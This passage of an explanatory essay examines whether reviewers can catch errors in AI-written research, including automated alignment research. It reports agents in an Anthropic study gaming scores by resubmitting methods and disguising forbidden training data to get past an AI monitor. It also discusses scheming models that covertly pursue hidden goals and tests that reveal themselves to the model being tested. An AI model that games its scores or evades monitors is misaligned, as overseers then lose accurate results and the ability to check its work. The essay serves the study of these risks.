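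*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) attributes the 2014 disagreement to subjectivity in the reviewers' assessments. Two people can reasonably disagree about whether a correct paper is interesting enough to accept, so these experiments don't show how many errors the committees missed.

A journal can measure missed errors directly by planting known mistakes in a manuscript and counting how many each reviewer reports. If it plants eight and a reviewer reports two, that reviewer's detection rate is 25%. The rate applies only to the kinds of mistake the journal thought to plant.

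### Agents working on the reviewers' own questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted better-informed reviewers than a conference usually provides. They took a central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave it to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. One or more of the researchers who wrote the original submission then reviewed the agent's paper. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, whereas conference reviewers often lack expertise in a paper's subject and don't have to verify every line.

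The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had to design a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After a few signals from inside the model failed, the agent concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same problems when they gave the same question to GPT-5.6 Sol.

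The reviewers had coauthored the study, knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the study's core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But most of the reviewers' objections concerned things that other experts could check, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

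An AI reviewer that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections and never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Showing that it can recognise good research would require testing it on some good papers too.

The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so a panel that saw only the plans might have approved them, much as Si's reviewers approved of ideas that later disappointed them.

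These reviewers had already produced the kind of work they were judging, so they knew where the difficulties were, like the First Proof referees who had seen a solution. The agents' papers were also fairly easy to reject because they were full of caveats and reported mostly negative results. A persuasive paper with a hidden error would be a harder test, especially on a question that no reviewer had studied.

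### When a mistake could do harm before anyone finds it

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider alignment research, where a later check may come too late. This research aims to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Under the plan they examine, AI agents would increasingly do the research themselves. Each generation would help estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If that probability seemed low enough, the developer would deploy the new model, which would then help assess its successor.

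Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. They argue that the plan could still fail, for these reasons:

- Some of the work has no clear criterion of success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. For example, researchers must decide what a model's honesty in tests implies about its behaviour in situations where it could do serious harm.
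- Training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, as in the earlier example of subtly wrong answers.
- Similar agents produce studies with similar weaknesses, so a large body of evidence may be much weaker than it looks.
- Developers can't safely rely on trial and error, because a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake in its assessment.

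A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge. People can't easily write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but they recognise one immediately. The concern is about tasks on which experts can be confidently wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Physicists corrected the mistake because experiments could expose it, and nobody came to serious harm in the meantime.

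A numerical example shows the problem of correlated evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies test for it. Each study never gives a false positive but misses a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent and none finds anything, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption and would find nothing whether or not the model is scheming. The same results then leave a probability of about 2.5%, which is 100 times higher, and further studies based on that assumption could hardly reduce it.

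A panel that reviewed the ten studies one at a time might find nothing wrong, because each could be careful and report its own uncertainty correctly. Someone would have to notice what the studies had in common. Comparing their errors in pairs, as Kohli did with AI judges, might not be enough, because the errors can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated.

### Would human researchers do better?

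Alignment research done by humans also contains errors and lacks safe feedback. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but expect reviewers to miss more errors in research done by AI agents. Agents can produce more studies than people can review carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. They may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that researchers are testing it, and a reviewer might not think to check the file's name.

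But unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to spot. One of Kirgis's reviewers called an agent's methods "bizarre" and had no trouble rejecting the paper. This is only limited reassurance, because training on reviewers' approval would probably remove such obvious oddities first. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect more undetected errors, but don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written and human-written alignment research. Their argument is therefore a better reason not to rely on approval than to predict that automated research will be worse.

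Rejecting evidence that reviewers can't follow would help here, as it does with convoluted code, but a wrong argument could still convince them. Debate and other forms of scalable oversight might make the reviewers more accurate by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. But people would still have to judge how much each piece of evidence matters. They would also have to combine the pieces without counting a shared assumption more than once, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't handle this well.

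### Using measurements instead of reviewers

Developers can also give AI agents research tasks that can be scored by measurement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, did this at Anthropic with agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each behaviour entirely hidden from the agents to check whether the improvements generalised.

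For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's results on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

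Chen and colleagues detected agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Some agents also tried to disguise forbidden training data to get past the AI monitor that had to approve their methods. None of the detected attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to evade detection could be more difficult to catch.

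They also tested something closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This suggests that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least for these ten behaviours.

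These results are a good answer for problems that developers already know how to measure. But the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to improve scores on alignment tests early on, while people decide what those scores mean. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Measurement also requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a benchmark captures the behaviour that matters. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark did not improve performance generally, so a high score on one test can be misleading even when the test is objective. Some of their benchmarks also used AI models to grade the answers, and those models can make mistakes.

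When OpenAI audited vetted test sets, it looked at problems that a strong model kept failing and found tests that rejected correct programs. In a safety benchmark, the more dangerous fault is a test that passes an unsafe model. Developers have less reason to look for this fault because it produces a good score. A hidden benchmark can catch the fault only if it doesn't have the same weakness.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how serious these problems are before anyone relies on automated alignment research. Researchers could give non-experts tasks that only experts can judge reliably, then check their answers against the experts' verdicts. They could also use research problems that people solved after an agent's training data ends, so the agent can't already know the results. Or they could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many a team of reviewers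 finds with AI help. Reviewers might miss more of the accidental errors that survive training because people tend to overlook them, so this count would only measure how well they detect deliberate ones.
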